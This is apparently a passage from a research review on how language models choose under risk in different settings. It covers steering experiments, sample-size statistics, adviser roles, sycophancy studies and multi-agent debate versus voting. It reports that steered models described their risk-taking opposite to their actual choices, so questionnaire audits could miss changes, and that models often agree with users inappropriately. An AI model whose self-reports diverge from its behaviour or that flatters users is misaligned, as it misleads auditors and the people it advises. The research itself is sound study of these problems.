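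Wording affects reasoning models less than conversational ones, at least when a problem states the odds. Ge and colleagues tried three prompt openings on eight models. The reasoning models still agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91 between their choices, compared with 0.31 between reasoning and conversational models. In the trolley problem, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-mini said yes in at least 86% of runs of every version. But the footbridge dilemma, like many investment decisions, has no answer that a model can simply calculate, and there o3-mini said yes in 2% of runs with the original prompt and 71% with a full description.

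### What a model says about risk and what it does

Researchers sometimes measure a model's risk preference with a questionnaire because it takes fewer resources than a series of decisions. If they use a questionnaire in one setting and decisions in another, they may mistake a difference between the model's questionnaire answers and its decisions for an effect of the setting.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether a model's self-reported attitude to risk and its risky choices come from the same source inside the model. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, to the activations as the model runs. One way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations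 for descriptions of a cautious person from those for descriptions of a bold one. Because steering acts inside the model, the same direction can be added when the model fills in a questionnaire and when it makes a risky choice. If both depended on a single attitude to risk, a direction that changed one should also change the other.

The experiment tested four open models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters, on two standard decision tasks. In one, the model turns over cards, and in the other it inflates a balloon. In both, the reward grows as the model continues, but a loss remains possible. The models also answered two questionnaires, one on willingness to take risks and one on general personality. The researchers compared nine ways of finding a direction and counted an effect only if it exceeded the average effect of random directions by more than 3.5 standard deviations.

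| Source of the direction | Cases in which behaviour changed | Cases in which self-report changed |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-taking or personality | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The model's own choices in a task | 16 of 16 | Few; the median effect did not count |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a task | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |

Descriptions of a daring person therefore made the models describe themselves as daring without making them take more risk. Directions based on the models' own choices had roughly the opposite effect. Task instructions seemed to change both, but some also mentioned quantities, for example by telling the model to turn over as many cards as possible. When the researchers removed the parts of the direction linked to quantities, answer formats and similar cues, only 32% of its effect on behaviour remained.

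Kocielnik and colleagues then combined a direction that changed behaviour with one that changed self-report. When they reversed the second direction, models reported more risk-taking while taking less risk, or reported less while taking more, in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. An auditor who relied on a questionnaire could therefore miss a large change in behaviour.

These results come from interventions, so they don't show how often a model's words and actions disagree in normal use. The models were also small by current standards, and each made single decisions rather than a long series. The directions that changed behaviour may have had little to do with risk in general. A direction found in one task kept only 7% of its effect in the other, which suggests a habit specific to the task. This counts against the idea that models have one general attitude to risk, though Sun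 and colleagues' evidence for stable rankings came from larger models.

Advice falls between a model's account of itself and its own choices, because a recommendation selects an option but describes what someone else should do. Experimenters therefore can't assume that advice matches either one.

### How much 500 runs can show

Suppose a researcher runs one advisory prompt 500 times and the model recommends the bet in 60% of runs. The runs are independent draws from the model's answers to that prompt, so they precisely estimate its rate of recommending the bet for that prompt. But the researcher wants to know about advice in general, and the runs don't show how the model would answer the many other prompts that could put it in the same role. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) points out that repeated answers from one model are not independent in the way that answers from different people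 are.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview many people from a few villages. With k runs of one prompt and a within-prompt correlation of r, the effective sample is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Here r is the share of the variation in choices that comes from differences between prompts. If r is 0, prompts make no difference and every run counts in full. Running a prompt a second time adds nothing if r is 1, because each prompt always gets the same answer. The value would be close to 0.9 if half of all suitable prompts led the model to take the bet in 97% of runs and the other half in 3%.

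At r = 0.9, the 500 runs count as 500 / (1 + 499 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent observations of the advisory setting. Spreading the 500 runs over more prompts helps much more than adding runs of the same prompt, because with one prompt n can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 1.1. The last column below gives the standard error of the difference between two settings, assuming 500 runs in each, unrelated prompts and an average rate of 50%.

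| Prompts per setting | Runs per prompt | Effective sample per setting | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1.1 | 67 |
| 10 | 50 | 11 | 21 |
| 50 | 10 | 55 | 10 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 3 |

Treating all the runs as independent gives a standard error of 3 points in every row. With one prompt per setting, the standard error for a claim about the settings themselves should be about 21 times as large.

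The severity of the problem depends on r, which nobody seems to have measured across the settings in which models choose under uncertainty. In a study of a different task, *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven models ten times whether each answer agreed with a reference answer. On a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, r was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings of an item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

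*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattering and overly agreeable answers from Gemini models, reports a correlation of only 0.171 between answers to the same prompt, across 350 prompts. Even so, its 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and its confidence intervals should have been about 2.3 times as wide. Every main effect kept its direction after the correction. The correlation probably understates how similar the answers are when one model repeats one prompt, because it was calculated across eight versions of the model and three sets of instructions.

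*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore advises researchers to plan their samples around the number of distinct prompts or similar independent units, not the number of responses. But if they run each prompt only once, they can't tell whether an unusual response is due to the prompt or to chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this confusion to a known error in experimental psychology. Ten runs of each of 50 prompts would be a reasonable compromise.

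### Adding one element at a time

An experiment that met these objections would start with a model choosing alone and add one element of the other settings at a time. The model could choose between a sure 40 and an even chance of 100 or nothing, and between other sure amounts and bets close to the point where it switches from the bet to the sure amount.

| Condition | What is new | What the difference from the previous row measures |
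|---|---|---|
| Alone | Nothing | (Starting point) |
| Alone, with as many turns | The model reconsiders its answer as often as a group member would | Extra length and revision |
| Labelled an adviser | A sentence says that the choice is a recommendation to a client | The role |
| Shown a client's plan | The client says which option she intends to take | The client's opinion |
| Shown fixed peer messages | The model reads messages copied from earlier discussions | Other models' arguments |
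| In live discussion | Peers reply to what the model writes | The exchange itself |

The odds, payoffs, stated goal, answer format and request for an explanation would stay the same. The order of the options would vary at random within every condition. Half of the clients would plan to take the bet, and the other half would plan to take the sure amount. A tendency to defer to the client would then cancel out in the average, so the analysis would also have to record whether the model followed the client's plan. Refusals need their own category, as Himmelreich recommends, because excluding them could make an adviser that often declines to answer look bold or cautious.

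The client remains in the prompt for the last two conditions, so the group is a panel of advisers. Repeating those conditions without the client would test groups that decide for themselves. A vote among models that answered separately would also be a useful control.

Every wording would appear in all six conditions, so that each one could serve as its own control. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* similarly paired each run that contained a new sentence with one that had the same model, background text and starting conditions, then averaged the differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. If the effect of a setting had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across wordings, the standard error with 50 wordings would be about 3 points, not counting noise in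 the runs.

The number of wordings a study needs depends on the size of the effect. In the cooperation game, the researchers drew repeated samples from their 268 configurations to see how many they needed for stable conclusions. A sample of four was almost always enough to identify the strongest of the five sentences. Samples of 40 matched the full study's conclusions on all five sentences only 80% of the time, mainly because one effect was close to zero. A large effect of the adviser's role should therefore show up with a few wordings, but showing that the role has almost no effect could take hundreds.

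None of this requires an especially large experiment. Running each of fifty wordings ten times in each of six conditions takes 3,000 runs per model for each decision problem, less than half the 6,500 that Barkett and colleagues ran with o4-mini. The live discussions, however, would need several responses per run.

### What each view predicts

A logistic regression can separate the possible sources of a difference. If p is the probability that model i takes the bet in problem j, under wording k and in setting l, then

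log(p / (1 − p)) = α + Mᵢ + Pⱼ + Wₖ + Sₗ + (MS)ᵢₗ.

The constant α sets the overall level. M is each model's general tendency to choose the bet, P is how attractive the bet is in each problem, and W is the effect of each wording. S is the average effect, across models, of a setting compared with deciding alone, and MS is how much each model's effect differs from that average. If S for the adviser's role were −0.7, the odds of choosing the bet would halve, so a rate of 50% would fall to 33%.

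The regression should treat the wordings as a sample from all possible wordings, let the effect of the setting vary between them, and count each live discussion only once. Otherwise it would repeat the error of counting runs as independent evidence.

If the setting decides the choice, the S terms should be large and stay large when the wording changes. Barkett and colleagues' results suggest a large effect when peers take part, but Study 4 of their experiment suggests that a personal stake may matter more than any of the six conditions. The MS terms should be larger the more the models differ in how they respond to a setting.

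The claim that models have stable attitudes has a strong and a weak form. If the strong form is true, S and MS are both close to zero and most of the differences lie between models, in M. The weak form is only that bolder models stay bolder than others, as Sun and colleagues found across tasks. The weak form is compatible with a large S, because a shift that affects all models equally leaves their order unchanged. A large S with a small MS would therefore support both the weak form and the claim that settings matter.

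Those who think that groups make choices their members would not make alone expect a model's choices to change little until it reads peer messages or joins a discussion. If fixed messages have as much effect as live ones, reading the arguments is enough to cause the change, and live exchange adds nothing. If the change appears as soon as a model working alone gets extra turns, the chance to revise explains it.

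Sceptics predict that the gap in choices between the usual prompts for each setting will shrink towards zero as the experiment matches each element. They also predict that choices will differ more between wordings than between settings. As with the poker results, a statistically non-significant difference would not be enough to prove them right.

### The case for comparing settings as they are

Defenders of the original experiments can reply that real settings also change many things at once. A working adviser has a client and long instructions, and must explain its advice. A group produces more text than a single model and has to reach agreement. A bank choosing between one model and a committee of three needs to know what each will do with all these features in place.

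Suppose that a model working alone takes the bet in 60% of runs, a committee in 40%, and a single model given as many turns as the committee in 42%. The sceptic can say that discussion itself accounts for only 2 points of the drop. Using the committee still reduces the bank's risk-taking by 20 points, but asking one model to reconsider would reduce it by 18 points at lower cost.

Matching can also hide an effect. To keep goals the same, an experimenter might instruct the model to maximise its average payoff in every setting. But in the cooperation game, an instruction to maximise earnings reduced contributions almost to zero, which left little room for anything else to lower them, so the researchers replaced it with a neutral instruction. In a choice between lotteries, an instruction to maximise average payoff could similarly make a reasoning model calculate the same answer in every setting.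 The matched test would then show no effect of setting because the instruction had determined the choice. A prompt that differs by a single line may also look artificial enough for a model to recognise it as a test.

Ge and colleagues warn that factors such as order, framing and explanation can combine in ways that their separate effects do not predict. For example, GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to the trolley problem was low only when the question was advisory and the description was missing. Researchers who test a series of small steps could miss such a combination, or attribute its whole effect to whichever element came last.

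The practical answer is to run both kinds of experiment. Alongside the matched conditions, researchers could test complete prompts like those that banks or advisers use, without removing their differences. The complete prompts would measure the total effect, which is what matters to a user, while the matched conditions would show where it comes from. The problem of the effective sample applies to the complete prompts too, because running one realistic adviser prompt and one realistic committee prompt 500 times each would still compare only two prompts.

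## Does being an adviser change the choice?

An adviser's prompt can differ from a lone decision-maker's in three ways. It may label the model an adviser, state what the client wants, and place the model in a live conversation with her. The label gives no information about whether a bet of 100 or nothing is better than a sure 40, but the client's needs may determine the answer. The client can explain those needs in a conversation, but she can also press for what she already wants to do. Experiments often combine several of these elements. In Barkett and colleagues' second study, for instance, the adviser had to judge a plan that a vice-president had already proposed.

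### Splitting a lottery prize with a charity

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate the label from the conversation, but it concerns generosity rather than risk. People entered in a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation. One group decided without advice, another first discussed the decision in a live text chat with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and a third first discussed it with another participant. About 420 of the 572 participants made a decision, and the other 150 or so served as advisers. Every split depended on the same lottery draw, so none was riskier than another, and the results have little bearing on risk attitude.

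The researchers also asked GPT-5.5 for a decision without a conversation. It gave the whole £97 to the charity in 20 of 20 queries when the prompt cast it as a participant, and did the same when the prompt cast it as an adviser. In the live chats, however, it named a sum in 64% of cases, averaging £36.70. Human advisers named a sum in 33% of cases, averaging £35.90.

The label had no visible effect, but the model recommended about £60 less in conversation. Chance cannot explain that drop, because the average of roughly 92 suggestions has a standard error of only about £1.90. The evidence on the label is weaker, because a model that gave everything in only 86% of queries would still have about a 5% chance of doing so 20 times out of 20. The test also could not have detected a label that made the model more generous, since £97 was the most it could give.

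An example in the adviser's instructions, in which someone called Alice keeps £50 and donates £47, may have contributed to the drop. Human advisers read the same example, which might partly explain why the two averages are so close. If the direct question to the adviser also included it, the example cannot have caused the drop by itself, since it had no such effect there.

The lower figure could also be sensible. GPT-5.5 loses nothing by giving away money it cannot spend, whereas a person who wins £97 has other uses for it and can mention them in a chat. The model received the participants' plans and circumstances through the conversation, so the experiment cannot show whether the difference came from one of these details or from the exchange. To find out, researchers could summarise each participant's plan and reasons in a single message and ask for one recommendation. An average near £37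 would mean that knowing about the client is enough to explain the difference, while one near £97 would mean that the back-and-forth is responsible.

### Frequent agreement, no detectable effect on donations

Maier and colleagues think the model came to resemble human advisers by accommodating the user's perspective. Another language model classified the conversations and marked 87% of the GPT-5.5 advisers as endorsing the participant's choice, openly or by implication, compared with 47% of the human advisers.

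The gap mostly reflects how often human advisers took no position, rather than a large difference in flattery. Half of the conversations with human advisers contained neither agreement nor disagreement, compared with 13% of those with GPT-5.5. Challenges were rare for both, at 3% for people and 0% for the model. When advisers did take a position, people agreed with the participant about 94% of the time and GPT-5.5 always did. People also wrote much less, averaging 65 words per conversation to the model's 525. The classification counted advice that built on the participant's plan as implicit agreement, and longer advice has more chances to do that.

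Participants rated GPT-5.5's advice as closer to their initial opinion than human advice and more reassuring (5.68 compared with 4.81 on a seven-point scale). They also found the model more trustworthy and convincing. But donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after a chat with GPT-5.5, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 without advice.

The experiment does not rule out that the model's advice had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for that effect, compared with no advice, runs from about £10 less to £1 more. In the researchers' Bayesian analysis, the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the model's advice made no difference as if it made one.

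People in the two advice groups also stated a provisional amount before the chat, and this accounts for about 69% of the variation in what they finally gave. They may have felt committed to that amount. GPT-5.5 probably did more than repeat people's plans, because its suggestions averaged £11 more than its group gave, but it named a sum in only some of the chats.

### Sycophancy and tailoring

A model that moves towards a client's wishes may be sycophantic, agreeing with her at the expense of accuracy or sound advice, or it may be tailoring its advice to her goals and circumstances, as a good adviser should. Both raise the rate of agreement, so the rate alone cannot distinguish them. It is especially uninformative about donations, because planning to give £20 is not a mistake that an adviser should correct.

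Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They produced 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement and labelled the claims in advance with labels such as invalid, contested or impossible to verify. A language model then sorted each reply into one of seven types, from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flagged replies that failed to challenge a claim when they should have. The model matched the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 examples.

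Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by almost 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation with a different person also raised it. Tailoring cannot explain that increase, because a stranger's conversation has no bearing on what this user needs. Prompt length does not explain it either, since a long analytical text slightly lowered inappropriate agreement.

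Part of this tendency may come from training. Companies train chat models on people's choices between pairs of answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of these choices and found that people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when the user was right, but a model could still learn from these cases that agreement is rewarded, and then agree with users who are wrong.

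The effect of user information on a model's compliance depends on the model's role. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models requests with and without a random description of the user's age, education, personality and similar traits. When users asked for personal advice, the descriptions made the models more comforting but less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. When users asked whether they had behaved badly, the descriptions did not change how the models assigned responsibility. In debates, the descriptions made the models more open to the user's position. One model, tested over ten rounds, also abandoned its position more often when its opponent argued from personal experience.

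Kelley and Riedl attribute the contrast to the model's role, which was adviser in some tasks and social peer in others. But the task changed along with the role. In the debates, the user expressed strong agreement or disagreement, whereas the researchers had cut the requests for advice down to their central question. A user who pushes may get agreement whatever role the model has. This could also reconcile Kelley and Riedl's findings with those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, whose messages used tactics such as flattery, emotional pressure and appeals to authority. Models also differ. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored profiles of users to more agreement, but found no increase in GPT 5.1 when it had context about the user.

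An experiment on risk could separate the two explanations by making a client's preference conflict with her plan. One client might value the bet of 100 or nothing at 30, and another at 55. Each would tell the model her valuation, then which option she intends to take.

| Value of the bet to the client | Her plan | Tailored advice | Sycophantic advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Sure 40 | Sure 40 | Sure 40 |
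| 30 | Bet | Sure 40 | Bet |
| 55 | Sure 40 | Bet | Sure 40 |
| 55 | Bet | Bet | Bet |

A client's plan can distinguish tailored advice from sycophantic advice only if it contradicts her preference. She has to state both, because a plan alone is good evidence of what she prefers, and following it may then be sound advice. A mistaken belief can also distinguish them. If she insists that the bet pays out four times in five when the stated odds are even, tailored advice uses the stated odds, while sycophantic advice uses hers.

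### Which facts about a client matter

Tailoring also depends on responding to the right facts. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* shows how three models from 2024 responded to a few of them. Each model filled in an investment company's questionnaire 100 times per condition, and five of the seven questions produced a risk score, which is higher for bolder investors. The opening line of the prompt told the model what kind of investor to be, changing one characteristic at a time. The average scores were:

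| Assigned investor | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No details | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Professional experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |

Wealth moved the scores by 16 to 24 points, far more than the 5 points that separated the models when the prompt gave no details. Age moved them by 3 to 10 points. The directions make sense, since a wealthy investor can absorb a larger loss and a young one has longer to recover from it. The effect of experience comes partly from the questionnaire, which includes questions about investment knowledge and investments the person has owned. The models answered as the investor, so their scores reflect assumptions about such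 investors, which may differ from the advice the models would give them.

When a client supplies many facts at once, her own account of her tolerance for risk can crowd out the others. *One Size Fits None* tested this with four GPT models, which recommended portfolios to 1,000 invented clients. Characteristics such as age, income and savings varied almost independently, so that the researchers could tell their effects apart. They fitted a simpler statistical model to predict the recommendations from the clients' details, and calculated the share of the predictive weight, s, that each detail carried. Their measure of concentration is

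C = Σ sⱼ²,

where the sum runs over the details. If ten details matter equally, C is 0.1, and if only one matters, C is 1. For GPT-4o's recommendations on shares, C was 0.78, about what a single detail with 88% of the weight would produce. Across most of the models, self-reported risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the weight. GPT-5.4, the largest of the newer models, used the details more evenly. Requiring a web search made portfolios more diversified, but it also made the three GPT-5.4 models' recommendations more alike from client to client.

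It is hard to say whether this reliance on risk tolerance is sycophancy or tailoring advice to the client. An adviser should respect what a client says about her tastes, but if she calls herself an aggressive investor but needs the money in two years, the adviser should point out the conflict. Self-reported tolerance is also unreliable, as the changed answers in Bakshi and colleagues' survey showed.

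A model's training can limit how far its advice adapts to a client who wants to take risks. In *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024) trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to be harmless, helpful and honest. After this training, 98% of its answers described it as risk-averse, and it invested less in risky assets. Explicit instructions to be risk-loving did not easily reverse the change. A model like this would give every client cautious advice, including those who had asked for risk, although today's assistants are much larger and trained differently.

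### Choosing a gamble for someone else

No large study appears to have given one model the same lotteries or portfolios and asked both which it would choose for itself and which it would recommend to a client. Studies of advice tend to make other comparisons. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) compares the share of savings that a model tells people to put into stocks with the share that retirement savers choose for themselves, and finds the two similar on average during working life. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) varies whether a client describes an investment as having a 60% chance of a positive outcome or a 40% chance of not having one.

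The closest evidence on risk still comes from Mikaelson and colleagues, who compared models' choices for different recipients. Five of the nine models were more cautious when a person received the payoff than when the model itself did. These were Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 (whose certainty equivalent fell from 9.50 tokens to 8.34), Llama 4 Maverick (10.44 to 9.58) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (9.50 to 9.10). The other four models showed no reliable difference.

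The models were prompted to estimate what the person would want, so their extra caution may reflect a prediction that people dislike risk. Claude Opus 5's choices for another AI support this reading. If it were more cautious with anyone else's tokens, its certainty equivalent should have been lower for another AI than for itself, but it was higher, at 9.48 tokens. Llama 4 Maverick and Kimi K3 were somewhat more cautious for another AI than for themselves, so general caution with others' tokens could still explain their results.

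People may behave in a similar way. Mikaelson and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Batteux and colleagues for the finding that people are often, though not always, more risk-averse when they decide for others. This makes the models' shift harder to interpret, because a model would become more cautious whether it was imitating how people choose for each other or trying to work out what this particular person wants.

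The shifts are modest even when the recipient and the stakes change together. In another condition, the person's tokens were worth 10 dollars each. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent was 1.42 tokens lower in this condition than when it chose for itself with tokens that had no use, the largest drop of any model. Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 0.27, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not change. If the drop were proportional for the bet of 100 or nothing, Kimi K3 would switch to the sure amount at about 41 instead of 48, so it would still narrowly prefer the bet to a sure 40.

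Mikaelson and colleagues also placed the models in more realistic stories, some of which made the model an adviser. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed close to risk neutrality as chief agricultural adviser to a region in drought and as a biologist advising a national park service, but they were strongly risk-averse as managers of a teachers' pension fund. For these two models, being an adviser mattered less than something about the pension fund. They may have been more cautious there because teachers would bear a loss, or because their training data contains a lot of cautious investment advice.

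In every story, the model still had to pick one option. A real adviser can explain both options and leave the choice open, and a real client can ignore the recommendation. A model might therefore recommend a gamble that it would not take for a client, because the client can still refuse it. Or it might recommend the safe option to avoid blame.

Refusals could also hinder a direct comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every request to choose for itself when the tokens had no use, and 69% of requests to choose for a person, so Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Its refusals depended heavily on how the choice was presented. In a story about how much autonomy an AI system should have, it refused 89% of requests when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Researchers who want to compare its advice with its own choices would need a wording that it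 answers in both roles.

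## Does discussion add anything to pooling separate answers?

Suppose that three copies of a model each choose the bet of 100 or nothing over a sure 40 in 70% of runs. They exchange no messages, and a majority vote settles what the group does. The group takes the bet if all three copies choose it or if exactly two do, so the probability is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

If each copy chooses the bet in 30% of runs, the group chooses it 21.6% of the time. Both groups look more extreme than their members, in the direction the members already favoured. A researcher could easily mistake this for group polarisation, even though no copy has changed its answer.

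### The baseline for a group

The effect grows with the size of the group. If each member chooses the bet 70% of the time, the majority chooses it with probability 0.837 in a group of five and 0.922 in a group of eleven. Requiring unanimity exaggerates the members' preference even more. If three members ignore each other but keep answering until all three answers match, they end on the bet in 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or 93%, of cases. By the same arithmetic, the 99.2% escalation rate that Barkett and colleagues reported for peers could arise without persuasion if each peer alone favoured the failing division 92% of the time.

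Researchers who compare a group only with a single model therefore attribute the effect of the decision rule to discussion. They also need to compare the group's choice with pooled answers, which they get by having members answer separately and combining those answers by the same rule. Pooling cannot explain the shift in moral ratings that Keshmirian and colleagues found, because they compared individual ratings and took no vote.

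The pooled figure should be calculated separately for each wording of the prompt. Suppose a model takes the bet 95% of the time under one wording and 45% under another, an average of 70%. The majority of three separate answers would then be to take the bet 99.3% and 42.5% of the time, an average of 70.9%. Someone who calculated the pooled figure from the overall 70% would expect 78.4%, and might conclude that discussion had made the group more cautious.

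### Why debate may change nothing on average

In multi-agent debate, each model answers a question, reads the others' answers and reasoning, then answers again. After a few rounds, a vote over the latest answers gives the group's decision. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit comes from the exchange and how much from the vote.

Their mathematical model represents a member's belief as a set of positive weights, one for each possible answer. The probability that the member gives an answer is that answer's weight divided by the total. After each round, the member adds 1 to each answer's weight for every member that gave that answer, including itself.

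Take three identical members with a weight of 7 on the bet and 3 on the sure amount. On average, 2.1 of their three answers favour the bet. The expected belief after one round is then (7 + 2.1) / (10 + 3), which is still 0.7. Particular groups do move. If all three happen to choose the bet, each member's belief rises to 10/13, or 0.77, and if none does, it falls to 7/13, or 0.54. Weighted by their probabilities, the rises and falls cancel. In general, if A is the total weight, N the number of answers read and p the belief in one option,

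E[pₜ | past] = (A·pₜ₋₁ + N·pₜ₋₁) / (A + N) = pₜ₋₁.

This process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Choi and colleagues state the result for the probability of a correct answer, but the proof works for any option. Under the same assumptions, discussion would also leave the average probability that a member takes a bet unchanged.

Debate does affect a vote held afterwards, because members who have read the same answers no longer vote independently. In the example, one round of debate lowers the probability that a majority takes the bet from 0.784 to 0.780. With starting weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which make the members much easier to sway, it drops to 0.745. Neutral discussion would therefore make a group's vote slightly less extreme.

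### Where the assumptions fail

The proof requires each member's belief to equal the average belief of the members whose answers it reads. This condition holds when the members are identical and all read each other's answers. Choi and colleagues show that it can fail when members in a line or a ring read only their neighbours' answers. It can also fail when the members differ.

If a bold model starts with weights of 9 and 1 and a neutral one with 5 and 5, their expected beliefs in the bet after one round are 0.87 and 0.53. Each has moved towards the other, but their average is still 0.7. If the bold model instead starts with weights of 27 and 3, its initial belief is the same but new answers change it less, and the average rises to 0.71. A member whose belief is harder to change can therefore move a mixed group towards its view without offering a better argument. Okada and colleagues' persona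 players compromised unequally in a similar way.

The model of debate also includes members' answers but not their reasons, so a guess and a complete proof each add 1 to an answer's weight. If members can recognise a good argument, correct answers should gain more support than the theorem allows.

Confidence could have the same effect. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let members attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to each answer and give confident answers more weight. Suppose three members each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one. If right answers count for 1.5 because members are surer of them, and wrong ones count for 0.5, the expected belief in the right answer rises from 0.60 to 0.65 in one round.

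This helps only if confidence tracks correctness, and language models often express high confidence in wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models to report their confidence accurately and to take other models' confidence into account. They also started debates from a varied set of answers, which makes it more likely that at least one model starts with the right answer but does not make later rounds favour that answer any more than before. They report that their methods beat ordinary debate and majority voting on six sets of questions. The training also rewarded correct answers, so the fairest comparison would be a vote among models with the same training.

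*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a theorem by Hu and colleagues (2025) that, unlike the martingale result, gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote. The theorem treats debate as inference about a hidden concept behind the question. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about what a message conveys. Experiments are needed to find out which assumptions fit real models.

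### Debate against voting in practice

Choi and colleagues gave seven sets of questions to groups of five copies of a small open model. The table shows the average share of correct answers when every member read all the others' answers.

| Model | One copy | Vote without debate | Two rounds of debate | Five rounds of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

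Two rounds of debate scored higher than a single copy, but a vote without debate scored higher still for both models. For Qwen, the advantage of voting over debate comes entirely from a set of 100 sums, on which voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate 76%. Across the other six sets, Qwen's voting averaged 73.2% and its debate 73.4%. Without the sums, Llama's debates still scored about 2.5 points lower than its votes.

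The researchers tracked members' average accuracy from round to round, which should stay level if debate is a martingale. It mostly did, but Qwen's accuracy on formal logic fell from 49% to 40% between the first and fifth rounds. The published round-by-round figures also seem to begin after the first exchange of answers. Qwen's separate answers to the sums were right 81% of the time, compared with 54% in the first published round. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 87% and 77%. On the other five sets, they differed by less than 2 points. If the figures do begin after an exchange, reading other answers substantially lowered accuracy on the two sets that involve calculation, where one might expect arguments to be easiest to check.

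Part of that harm could come from how answers are scored. Choi and colleagues found that whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how the final answer is extracted from a model's text. On the school mathematics problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67% with an older extraction method. When they told models to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%. Some earlier reports that debate beats voting may therefore have arisen because the software failed to read some answers.

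Debate can lower accuracy even when a group mixes models of different ability. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate on three question sets, using 100 questions from each and repeating the test five times. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and question set. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after debate, by 0.8 to 8 percentage points. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, occurred on general exam questions in a group of one Llama and two Mistrals.

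Many of the smaller changes are within sampling error, and debate raised accuracy in six of the ten groups on school mathematics. Whether debate appears to help can depend on the baseline. On the same mathematics problems, three Llamas solved 84.2% after debating, about 8 points more than a single Llama (76.4%) but about 3 points less than a vote among the three before they debated (87.6%).

### Three different models in a chat room

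The best evidence that discussion can beat pooling comes from *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), which used three small models from different companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Each model first answered privately and wrote a short justification. One copy of each then joined a chat of up to ten rounds, where they tried to agree using messages of about seven words. Each model's first answer stayed private unless it mentioned that answer in the chat. In three of the four studies, each model then read the transcript and answered privately again.

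In the first study, the models estimated how many plastic disks were in the jar shown in each of 14 photographs. The researchers measured error on a logarithmic scale, so that guessing twice the true number counts as much as guessing half. The average of a group's three separate estimates had a mean squared error of 0.195, which means it was typically wrong by a factor of about 2.8. The estimates that groups agreed on after discussion had a mean squared error of 0.164, or a factor of about 2.5.

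The other studies also favoured discussion. Groups' ratings of 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference were closer to the conference's decisions than the average of their members' first ratings. When models looked for hidden sabotage in transcripts of another model's work, agreed ratings were more accurate than pooled ones in 19 of 25 sabotage cases. Agreed forecasts for the 2026 football World Cup were more accurate than pooled ones for 31 of 44 events.

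These counts are more informative than the p-values reported with them, which are as low as 10⁻⁸³ for the paper's main comparisons of whole crowds. Those p-values come from comparing 2,000 random subsamples of the same answers, so drawing more subsamples would make them smaller without adding any evidence. Within groups, the gains are small to moderate, between 0.25 and 0.40 standard deviations.

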